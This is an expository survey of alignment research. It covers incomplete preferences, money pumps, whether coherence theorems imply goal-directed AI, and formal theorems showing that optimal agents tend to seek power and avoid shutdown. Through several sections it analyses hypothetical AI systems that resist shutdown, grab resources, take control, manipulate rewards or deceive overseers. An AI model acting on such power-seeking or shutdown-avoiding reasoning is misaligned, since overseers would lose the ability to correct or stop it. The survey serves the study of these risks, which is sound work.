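John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had earlier proposed a different rule for agents with gaps, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This agent keeps A when somebody offers B, so nobody can lead it to A-minus. But if accepting B would have led to an offer of A-plus, the agent misses a guaranteed improvement by keeping A.

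Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such missed gains would push agents to complete their preferences. An agent could commit in advance to accept certain trades that it has no preference about, because they sometimes lead to something better. With enough such commitments, it would behave as if it had a preference in every case.

Thornley answered with a broader rule that covers future options as well as past ones. If the agent can see that A-plus, an improvement on A, is available by way of B, it doesn't settle for A. It gets the improvement without forming a preference between A and B. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades are coming, and that small, fully known decision trees make the rule look better than it is.

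Thornley replied with a dilemma. If the agent knows a better result is available, or even just knows its probability, it can take this into account and avoid domination. If it knows neither, it won't notice it has lost anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change.

The second half of this dilemma applies only to an agent that revises itself. A training process can count the missed gain in the agent's score even if the agent never learns about it. Thornley accepts this, and says training may make complete preferences hard to avoid.

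He also calculates how much a designer could gain by completing the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. In some cases choosing B would have led to A-plus, so choosing A is a mistake. In the others choosing A would have led to B-plus, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability *p* and the two cases are equally common, its chance of a mistake is

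0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever the value of *p*. A fixed preference for A or B gains nothing. If the first case occurs 60% of the time, always choosing B cuts the chance of a mistake to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid these mistakes while keeping its gaps. In this example, then, optimisation favours completeness when the losses are lopsided, but it favours foresight more.

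Gaps in an agent's preferences might also close without any pressure. An agent normally resists changes to its preferences because they would lead it to make choices it now considers worse. Thornley concedes that this doesn't clearly protect a gap. An agent with no preference between A and B doesn't consider A a worse choice, so it has little reason to stop itself from coming to prefer A. This is a problem for Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to build AI that doesn't resist shutdown.

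Commenters disagreed about whether a capable system would have many gaps in its preferences. One expected an advanced AI to work out whether it valued the egg or the album more, at least when the stakes were high. Gustafsson adds that completeness doesn't require a stored ranking of every pair of options. An agent could rank options when it needs to, as a calculator works out sums without storing a list of them. Other commenters suggested that an AI might learn incomplete preferences from humans, or find that a full ranking takes too much computation. It might also have been trained to take a default action in unfamiliar situations.

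### Petersen's theorems, and acting as if complete

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's defence into a set of theorems. He built on Richard Bradley (2015), who argued in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley reached a similar conclusion from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari.

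Petersen's agents satisfy a weaker condition than the four axioms. If a chain of options leads from X to Y, and the agent likes each option at least as much as the next, then it doesn't strictly prefer Y to X. This rules out cycles in the agent's preferences but allows gaps. At each point, the agent considers the plans it finds acceptable and discards any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids certain losses and doesn't miss certain gains, even under uncertainty, if it knows what choices it might face.

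Some critics doubt that such an agent really differs from an expected-utility maximiser. After it chooses A over B, Thornley's rule makes it choose A over B-minus, as though it preferred A. Each choice adds restrictions of this kind. Thornley agrees that after a wide enough variety of choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, though he thinks this might take a very long time or never happen.

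Petersen responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that stands five metres from a bale of hay and five metres from a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will stop. But either choice would have been acceptable, so its walk doesn't show that it already preferred one to the other.

Petersen proves limits on how far the agent's gaps can close when it faces choices it didn't foresee. No gaps close if the new choices involve only options it already knew about, but some may close if new options appear. However, if the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, its choice between the groups' best options stays open no matter how many choices it has made. So with A, A-minus and B, the choice between A and B stays open.

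The result about groups doesn't apply to every gap in an agent's preferences. The owner of the egg and the album might prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album, but still be unable to compare the egg alone with the album. Because the owner can compare the egg plus a million dollars with each of them, the options don't fall into separate groups, and Petersen's guarantee doesn't cover them.

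A commenter on Petersen's post raised a more practical objection. If an agent picks one acceptable plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit this plan, the people affected by its behaviour may not care that it could have picked another. This is a strong objection to the hope that gaps in an AI's preferences will make it easier to control. The gaps still matter to a forecaster, because before the agent picks a plan there is no single utility function to predict from.

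Bales doubts that full immunity to money pumps is worth what an agent would have to give up for it. That doubt is separate from this debate, because it would apply even if every gap did expose an agent to loss.

### What strong optimisation would still produce

If nothing forces an agent's preferences to be complete, they still have a structure, though a weaker one than a single utility function provides. A commenter on Thornley's post conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random before a game and then played to maximise it. The agent prefers X to Y only if every function it could have picked ranks X higher. Thornley replied that this roughly matches an existing theorem.

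Two utility functions are enough for the example of the egg and the album. Both assign 2 to A and 1 to A-minus, but the first assigns 3 to B and the second assigns it 0. An agent using the first function ends up with B and one using the second keeps A, so neither ends up with A-minus.

Earlier, the agent switched from the day in town to the gamble when the chance of the sea reached 60%. With a gap, there may be no exact switching point. Suppose the agent always chooses the town when the chance of the sea is below 55%, always gambles when it is above 65%, and might do either in between. The town is then worth somewhere between 5.5 and 6.5, on the scale where the sea is worth 10 and home 0. An observer can still predict that the agent will choose a 50% chance of the town, worth between 2.75 and 3.25, over a 25% chance of the sea, worth 2.5. If the chance of the sea rises to 30%, worth 3, the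 observer can't predict the choice.

Expected utility would be a poor guide to many of an agent's choices if the gaps in its preferences were wide, but narrow gaps would hardly matter. One commenter thought an agent with a gap differed only slightly from an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. The theorems don't establish how many gaps an actual AI would have.

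We can still predict that optimisation will remove cycles and foreseeable waste. An agent under strong optimisation shouldn't keep paying for circular taxi rides, or give up A and later accept A-minus when it could foresee both choices. The case for transitivity is less secure, as Thornley is unsure whether a money pump can establish it. Agents that know their future trades can avoid the losses, but he has come to doubt that real AI systems will have this knowledge.

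This also complicates the claim that agents more reliably behave as expected-utility maximisers as they become more capable. Memory and foresight allow an agent to avoid losses while its preferences remain incomplete, and both probably improve with capability. Greater capability could therefore make waste rarer while weakening one of the pressures towards complete preferences.

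## Does maximising expected utility mean pursuing goals in the world?

If optimisation did produce an agent with fully coherent preferences, without the gaps that Thornley defends, that agent would choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Writers on AI have often concluded that such an agent would also have goals, so that it would steer the world towards certain outcomes in many different circumstances and gather resources on the way. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) challenged this inference. Shah argued that a utility function can be about anything, so every possible behaviour maximises one.

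### A utility function for a robot that twitches

A robot that does nothing except twitch can count as an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose it twitches left or right at each of three steps, and goes left, left, right. If we assign that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven possible sequences a utility of 0, the robot gets the highest utility available.

The same trick works for any behaviour. A history is the full record of the agent's actions and what happens in the world. For any rule an agent might follow, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which all the agent's actions fit the rule and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then guarantees the highest possible utility, even if chance affects what happens in the world.

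Shah's version adds up utility step by step, giving the agent 1 each time it acts as the rule prescribes. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper on the construction pointed out a small flaw. Suppose the rule makes the robot twitch off a table at the first step and break, so it earns only 1. By disobeying once, the robot would lose that 1 but could obey for nine more steps and earn 9. Giving the agent nothing from the moment it first breaks the rule fixes this.

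Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action starting with the letter A, and one that follows a randomly generated list of actions. It is hard to see how anyone could exploit these agents, because they don't seem to want anything they could lose. Even the circular taxi rides aren't a mistake if the agent values the round trip. Grace compares this to a person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. As in a money pump, the traveller ends up back where they started with less money, but they have had the holiday they wanted.

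Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows all this because it leaves open what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be the state of the world at one moment or an entire history. In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way of summarising choices compactly. An agent facing 100 possible outcomes has 4,950 pairs to choose between, but a utility function needs only 100 numbers to determine all those choices, along with the agent's choices between lotteries. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers.

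Shah also asked readers to imagine a universe without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. A dangerous AI would presumably still be dangerous there. But without chance there are no lotteries, so the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking. Shah thought that any argument deriving a catastrophe from transitivity alone must have gone wrong somewhere.

### Twitching, and wanting to twitch

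A commenter objected that a twitching robot could be a threat, since it might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah agreed that this would be true of a superintelligent robot that tried to maximise its number of twitches. But a robot that merely twitches doesn't try to keep itself working. If it breaks down, its behaviour fits a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at exactly that moment. The two robots might behave identically for years and differ only when somebody tried to switch them off.

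Arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that have goals, like the robot that wants to twitch. Shah notes that Omohundro's paper on AI drives begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Omohundro then derives expected-utility maximisation and the instrumental goals from that definition, so he assumes from the start that the AI has goals. The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic also depends on the kind of function. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a slight error might only mean assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe.

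Shah answers the objection that the twitching robot isn't intelligent by saying that it could contain an accurate model of the world that has no influence on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about the people who build AI and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

### Ngo's search for a better definition

In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether a narrower definition of coherence would escape the problem. He first tried defining preferences over states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment. This definition makes the taxi agent incoherent, but it also rules out many ordinary goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell from any single snapshot whether she had succeeded, because records get lost or falsified. Shah suggested to Ngo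 the case of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely believing she had played the rest.

Preferences over histories can express these goals, but they also make any observed sequence of actions coherent. Ngo argued that preferences over states eventually have the same problem. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. An observer who sees only a limited number of choices can always find some strange set of beliefs that would justify them. Nobody ever returns to exactly the same state, either. The taxi passenger arrives back in Berkeley older and with new memories, and could value this state differently from the one they left.

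We can rule out these excuses by describing outcomes in terms of features that people care about, requiring reasonable beliefs and allowing only a little indifference. These restrictions are sensible, but they don't follow from the axioms. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

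Shah's argument is strongest when an observer can only watch what an agent does. Engineers can also test what an AI would do in situations that never arise, and a commenter argued that the construction works less well against such evidence. Shah agreed that coherence rules out some behaviour when it applies to everything a system would have chosen, but he maintained that it doesn't imply danger without further assumptions about the world or the utility function.

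### When a utility function helps with prediction

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in 2019 that the logic was sound but missed an important connection. The twitching robot's utility function is useless to a forecaster, who would have to know how the robot will twitch before writing the function. A short program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot just as well as a huge program that models the world and works out which action scores highest.

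It is usually easier to predict a chess program's next move by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez proposed calling a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as an expected-utility maximiser. We would predict such a system by imagining what we would do if we had its goal, and for most goals that includes staying in operation and getting more computing power.

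Shah answered that many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by supposing that the laptops want things, yet they needn't fear that laptops will take over. A definition based on the observer's best model partly measures the observer's ignorance. Fernandez had offered a second version, based on the shortest program that predicts the system, which avoids much of this problem. The length of that program depends only slightly on the choice of programming language. Fernandez replied to the laptop example that a system becomes more dangerous as the optimiser in our best model of it becomes more powerful, so a mouse can be goal-directed but harmless.

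Fernandez's definition shows what a useful claim about expected utility would look like, but it doesn't establish that capable systems will satisfy the definition. Fernandez expected that most systems more intelligent than their observers would, but left the argument for later. Another commenter saw a practical difficulty, because to check whether a proposed design fits the definition, we would have to work out how it would behave, and we could then check directly whether it would deceive us.

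The commenter who repaired Shah's construction gave a different reason to expect agents to pursue goals. If an agent receives one yes-or-no observation per step, after 100 steps it could have seen any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sequences. A rule that prescribed an unrelated action for each sequence would need a table too large to build. Real systems must therefore follow simpler rules, and perhaps pursuing a goal is among the simplest that work. But as Shah pointed out, a randomly twitching robot is easy to build, so a limit on size doesn't exclude pointless behaviour.

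### Grace's case for a push towards goals

Grace objected that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, whereas a forecaster needs probabilities. Coherence could be compatible with every behaviour and still make some much more likely.

She also argued that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither partner will let the other drive. Both cars are still, but we expect the second couple to settle their quarrel eventually and leave.

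An AI might be in a similar position. Grace describes an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. If the assistant actually wants its owner to have a good membership and keep their money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though someone could invent a utility function that favours these exact purchases.

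Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent works towards an outcome on six days out of ten and against it on the other four, it makes two days' net progress. It would make ten if it worked towards the outcome every day. She also thinks the changes will usually leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. An agent that wavers over whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride dolphins or perform one exact series of twitches.

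Shah largely agreed, replying that coherence arguments can explain how weak goals become strong ones if an agent already cares about fairly simple things. He disputed the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions within a field, might not care about anything, and he similarly doubted that GPT-3, an early large language model, did. Grace accepted that the push towards goals probably vanishes for systems that start with none, but neither of them knew how strong it is in other systems.

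Ngo raised a more basic objection to Grace's argument, which depends on preferences inside the agent. To explain what these preferences are, Grace suggests looking for a tendency to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behaviour, and under a behavioural definition, any behaviour counts as maximising some utility function.

Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a video game. One could prove theorems about health points within the game, and real people have something similar, since enough damage kills them, but medicine has no well-defined quantity of this kind. Another commenter replied that a proof that doctors should triage patients as if the patients had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that the concept might help with triage, but said it would be a bad guide for designing an artificial liver. By the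 same reasoning, utility could help to roughly forecast what an AI will do even if it reveals little about how the AI works. Grace needs more than rough forecasts for her argument, because she has to say which internal conflicts an AI will notice and repair.

### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, avoid Shah's construction by restricting what utility can depend on. In their setting an agent moves between states over a fixed number of steps, without any uncertainty, and only the state at the end has value. They work backwards from the end. The value of being in state S at time *t* is the highest value the agent can still reach:

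V(S, *t*) = max V(S′, *t* + 1),

where the maximum covers every state S′ that the agent can move to in one step. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value.

Suppose an agent can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is. If this behaviour is optimal, state A must be worth at least as much as state B, because the agent stays in A when it could go to B. It also stays in B when it could go to A, so the two must have equal value. The same holds for every pair, so the agent's behaviour isn't optimal for any goal that favours some final states over others. Nor is the behaviour of a robot that twitches on the spot, provided it could have gone somewhere else.

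The taxi agent fails too, if only the final city matters and it can reach any city by taxi. Its circular trip is optimal only if the three cities are equally good, and in that case it had no reason to pay for a ride.

The general theorem links such inconsistencies into chains. If a policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A when both are available, the final states it then reaches from A and B must be equally valuable. When chains of this kind connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only for an agent that values them all equally. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some goal that values some final states more than others. Wentworth and Lorell also extend the result to policies that make small mistakes. If a policy is always within one point of the best achievable value, inconsistent choices between A and B show that their values differ by at most one point.

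The theorem doesn't require anyone to offer the agent a trade, so it also avoids the objection that money pumps are rare in practice. But the proof works only if the agent knows which state it is in.

The restriction to final states is essential because, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards if an agent can also get rewards along the way. They compare this to electric fields. A physicist who can place charges freely can produce any field, but fields must obey strict equations where there are no charges. Coherence is similarly informative about choices that an agent makes for the sake of something much later.

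One reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* accepted the mathematics but asked why a superintelligence would have the restricted kind of utility function that the theorem assumes. The reader complained that people defend the harmless claim that some utility function fits an AI, then draw conclusions that require a much more specific one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares about final states, so it gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would.

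### Where the missing assumption could come from

Coherence constrains behaviour only if we assume that an agent cares mainly about later states of the world, described coarsely enough to leave out irrelevant details. One of Ngo's commenters suggested treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process is likely to care about the difference. Two random patterns of twitches then count as one outcome, so no utility function can favour one over the other. An agent that is indifferent to everything could still twitch at random and maximise expected utility, so we would also have to exclude that case.

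In a much later comment, Yudkowsky wrote that Shah's objection had missed the point. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the rewards often depend on outcomes. Strategies that run in circles get less reward, so training would remove a preference for histories full of circular trades. He argued that, for a similar reason, animals mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

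Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was combining two claims: that an AI will care about outcomes, and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and survival. Coherence arguments help with the second claim, and Yudkowsky's appeal to training supports the first. This commenter thought the first claim very likely true of future powerful AI, but wanted people to argue for it openly.

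The same discussion included an example of how the assumption can fail. In a pretend stock market, a class of teenagers might not care how much fake money they finish with and only want prices to show numbers they find funny, so they would leave easy profits unclaimed. Someone replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people who behaved coherently. That is true if the market removes losers, but not if the teacher hands out fresh money every lesson. Whether AI training resembles a market that removes losers depends on what it grades.

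### Does the assumption become safer as capability grows?

Developers increasingly train AI on results, for instance by rewarding a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. If longer and harder tasks require more of this training, more capable systems may also care more about outcomes. In *Foom and doom 2*, Steven Byrnes attributes to Yudkowsky the strong view that a superintelligence would behave as a pure consequentialist, an agent that cares only about consequences, unless somebody invents a technique to prevent it. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's words don't go that far. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which AI systems are left alone to make intellectual progress for what would feel to them like centuries. What they first learned from human text would gradually lose its influence, until their behaviour came entirely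 from selection for consequences.

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) makes the opposing case that useful agents can have preferences about their own actions. Suppose one trading program maximises only profit, and a second copies its trades whenever they would be legal and otherwise makes no trade. The second program also maximises a utility function, and it earns the same profit when the first program's trades are legal. By a rough estimate, creating it requires one extra training run. Chess programs show that an agent can be superhuman while choosing only among legal moves. Another method, called MONA, rewards an agent for its current step and adds an overseer's judgement of the action, so the agent has less to gain from manipulating its reward over several steps.

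Preferences about the whole course of events can even be safer than preferences about only the final outcome. In another discussion, a commenter imagined an AI that wants a particular person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock that person away safely, take control of everything and hand over control later. An AI that wanted the person to keep power throughout would have no reason to choose that plan.

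The two trading programs suggest how capability might matter. If training grades only profit, it favours the program without a legal rule whenever an illegal trade is profitable. A more capable trader will find more such trades, so following the rule will cost it more profit. The rule can survive if training also grades actions, but *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* concedes that this is harder to do, because a firm learns its profit every day while courts take far longer to decide what was legal. For very advanced systems, overseers may not be able to tell whether an action was deceptive.

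How much a system cares about outcomes probably depends most on how much of its training rewards results alone, and over how long a period. Training of this kind may increase with capability, but developers have some control over it. Two equally capable systems could care about outcomes to very different degrees if their developers graded them differently.

### What the participants still dispute

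Few people now dispute Shah's narrow logical point that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour. A reviewer who doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the mistake of thinking they do still agreed with Shah on this. But Shah has also said that developers are likely to build goal-directed agents. When he wrote his essay, he didn't expect reinforcement learning with large neural networks to lead to general intelligence. He later thought it had a better chance, which made him expect powerful AI to be more goal-directed, though he didn't think it was clear that such training produces goals.

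The reviewer and Shah still disagreed about planning. Shah argued that an AI might find good plans for people to carry out without trying to gain resources or protect itself, and offered Google Maps as an example. The reviewer answered that people gave Google Maps its model of the world, but a generally intelligent system has to build its own. Any sufficiently good model, the reviewer argued, will include the fact that resources and survival are useful. The reviewer also thought it mattered little who carries out the plan, because a person who blindly follows a plan they can't understand becomes an extension of the AI.

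## Why would almost any goal favour gaining resources and options?

If an AI cares about outcomes, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour without knowing which outcomes it prefers. Bostrom argues that resources and survival are useful for a wide range of goals. Several researchers have tried to prove this by counting the goals that favour keeping options open.

### A simple count

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an AI must choose between shutting down, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which lets it choose among *n* others. We don't know its goals, so we draw the utility of each outcome independently and at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

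Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes has the same chance of being the best, so the best one requires staying on with probability

*n* / (*n* + 1).

Some goals favour shutdown, but their share shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. The share of goals that favour an alternative is 50% when there is one alternative, 90% when there are nine and 99% when there are 99.

Now suppose that staying on carries a 20% risk of an outcome worth 0. Staying on is then worth 0.8 times the best of the *n* outcomes. The best of *n* such random draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), and the chance that shutdown is worth less than some number between 0 and 1 is that number itself. The probability that the AI prefers to stay on therefore falls to

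0.8 × *n* / (*n* + 1),

which is 72% when *n* is 9 and 79% when *n* is 99. It can never exceed 80%. More options strengthen the prediction, but the risk sets a ceiling on it.

### Resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) addressed the objection that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. They modelled a universe made of separate regions. The actions available to an agent in each region depend on the resources it sends there, and those actions can consume resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region.

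An agent that is indifferent to the region where people live can still gain from interfering there if it can extract resources without a lasting loss, as with solar panels that recover the energy used to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if these resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. An agent that cares about the region will also extract them if the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

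They also describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one of, say, eight bits, which it doesn't care about. If the other regions contain at least eight 0s, every optimal strategy burns at least seven of the eight bits in the region the agent doesn't care about.

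An agent in this model would trade with people only as long as trading gained it more than taking their resources by force. But the model assumes that the agent can always find the best strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system might not. Their theorems also don't measure how many goals would benefit from extra resources.

### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues did count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Shah co-authored the paper, which is consistent with his earlier criticism because the paper assumes from the start that an agent maximises rewards that depend on states of the world.

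They used a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, with a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. Every state has a reward, but a reward *t* steps away counts for only γ^*t* of its full value, where γ, the discount rate, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible total discounted reward.

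Turner and colleagues fixed the states and the possible moves but left the rewards open, because the rewards represent the unknown goal. They then defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from *s*, and the average covers all the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

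If the rewards are random draws between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent receives the same reward forever. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

### What "most goals" means

These figures depend on drawing rewards evenly between 0 and 1, and an AI's goals might not follow that pattern. Turner and colleagues therefore compared goals without choosing a distribution. They took a reward function and considered every permutation of it, meaning every way of assigning its rewards to the states.

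A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), illustrates this with Pac-Man. Suppose the game has three possible endings. A ghost kills the player immediately, the player survives and gets a cherry, or the player survives and gets an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Immediate death is worth 10 in two of them, and one of the fruits is worth 10 in the other four. Any three different values would give the same count.

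Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions when, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first option as favour the second. This is a fairly weak sense of "most", since it allows a tie. It also counts every permutation equally, although the paper notes that designers try to choose good rewards and may be more likely to choose some permutations than others.

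### Why keeping options open tends to be optimal

In another of their examples, which Thorstad also uses to explain the theorem, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't reverse its choice. Each room leads to two positions. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either position or move between them. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one, and must leave the other as soon as it arrives.

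The right-hand room therefore offers a copy of everything in the left-hand room, plus an extra place to stay. Turner and colleagues proved that in such cases the choice with more options is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount rate. That choice also leads to more power for most reward functions.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left-hand room strictly better with one that favours the right. It forms the second by swapping the rewards on the left with those of the matching places on the right, so the agent can now get on the right everything that made the left attractive. Each reward function that favours the left has its own partner, so at least as many favour the right as favour the left.

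A second theorem covers shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the case where γ approaches 1. That average depends on where the agent ends up, and shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states instead, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli later replaced "most" with a number. If one set of options contains *n* copies of another, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the permutations favour the larger set or rank the two equally. In the example with two rooms, the agent has three places to stay, one on the left and two on the right, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the permutations. For the full game of Pac-Man, they suggest that as few as one reward function in a million might favour immediate death.

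However, the action that brings the most power isn't always the best one, because an agent that already knows what it wants may have no use for extra options. In a counterexample that also appears in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one path leads towards three possible final positions and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first path gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of goals, because the second path is more direct for the rest.

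### Where capability comes in

This counting argument does not require the agent to be very intelligent. Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for agents that choose at random with a bias towards better outcomes, and even for agents that always choose the worst outcome by their own standards. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that always chooses the worst outcome still avoids the ghost for four of the six permutations.

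Capability matters because an agent can choose only among outcomes that it can bring about. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. If each kind of item has some positive value, leaving that room is optimal for a perfect player under at least three-quarters of the permutations of those values among the items. But DQN, an early game-playing system, never got the key, so no choice of item values could have trained it to leave the room. A later system, Go-Explore, could explore far more of the game, so its behaviour could depend on the value of items beyond the first room.

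Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be easier to redirect towards different outcomes in this way, and that the agents these algorithms train will therefore tend more strongly to seek power. The game supports the claim about redirection for one kind of improvement, better exploration. It doesn't show how quickly the set of achievable outcomes grows with other measures of capability.

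An agent's patience matters too. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered an agent that has learned a random goal from all those consistent with its training, then enters an unfamiliar situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. If all rewards are zero or positive, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of its possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, where *n* is the number of states the agent can keep returning to and values enough despite the delay. More patience can therefore increase *n*.

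Suppose one such state takes ten steps to reach, after which the agent can stay there. With γ = 0.8, the future visits together count for γ⁹/(1 − γ), or about 0.67 of an immediate visit. This is less than the one visit that the shutdown state counts for, so the distant state doesn't add to *n*. With γ = 0.9, the future visits count for about 3.9, so the distant state does add to *n*. A more patient agent therefore has more reasons to avoid shutdown, even if it is no better at achieving anything.

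### Tarsney's random agents

Turner and colleagues' results assume agents that add up rewards over time. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) dropped that assumption. His agents move through a decision tree, which branches at each choice or chance event, until they reach one of at least three final outcomes. They maximise expected utility but can rank the outcomes in any way. From each point in the tree, an agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries over those outcomes.

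To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random under three conditions:

1. Symmetry. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't make a utility function more or less likely.
2. Regularity. Every region of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's.
3. Non-uniformity. There is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals.

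Many distributions satisfy these conditions, and Tarsney wants results that hold for all of them. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it chooses that position with probability 1.

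### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In the simplest comparison, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one travel pass lets an agent choose between the sea and the town, while a second offers the sea, the town or home. If the agent likes home best, it takes the second pass. Otherwise the passes are equally good and it picks one at random. If each place is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the second pass with probability 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3.

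Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this example. Having more lotteries to choose from never makes an agent worse off, and some agents will strictly prefer one of the new lotteries to their original options. Convergence is therefore strict, but it isn't absolute, because many agents have no use for the new lotteries.

A stronger comparison, which Tarsney calls interiority, requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose the first position gives the sea, the town and home a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, the agent can raise any one of them to 1/2, which puts the others at 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three will choose the second position and raise the probability of its favourite. Convergence is absolute in cases like this (Proposition 2).

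An agent will also take some risk to gain power of this second kind. Suppose it values the three places at 1, 0.5 and 0. The first position is worth 0.5 and the second 0.625. The agent will try to reach the second position if the attempt has less than a 20% chance of ending in its worst outcome, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

Tarsney argues that several familiar instrumental goals roughly fit these definitions. An agent that survives could usually get the same result as a destroyed agent by doing nothing, so survival keeps every lottery available and adds others. Free information can't remove any lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may come close to expanding the set of available lotteries in every direction, although Tarsney thinks the case for these resources requires more idealisation.

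### When options involve trade-offs

Real choices rarely satisfy either definition, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of outcomes by size, whatever outcomes they contain. He does this by relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues permute rewards.

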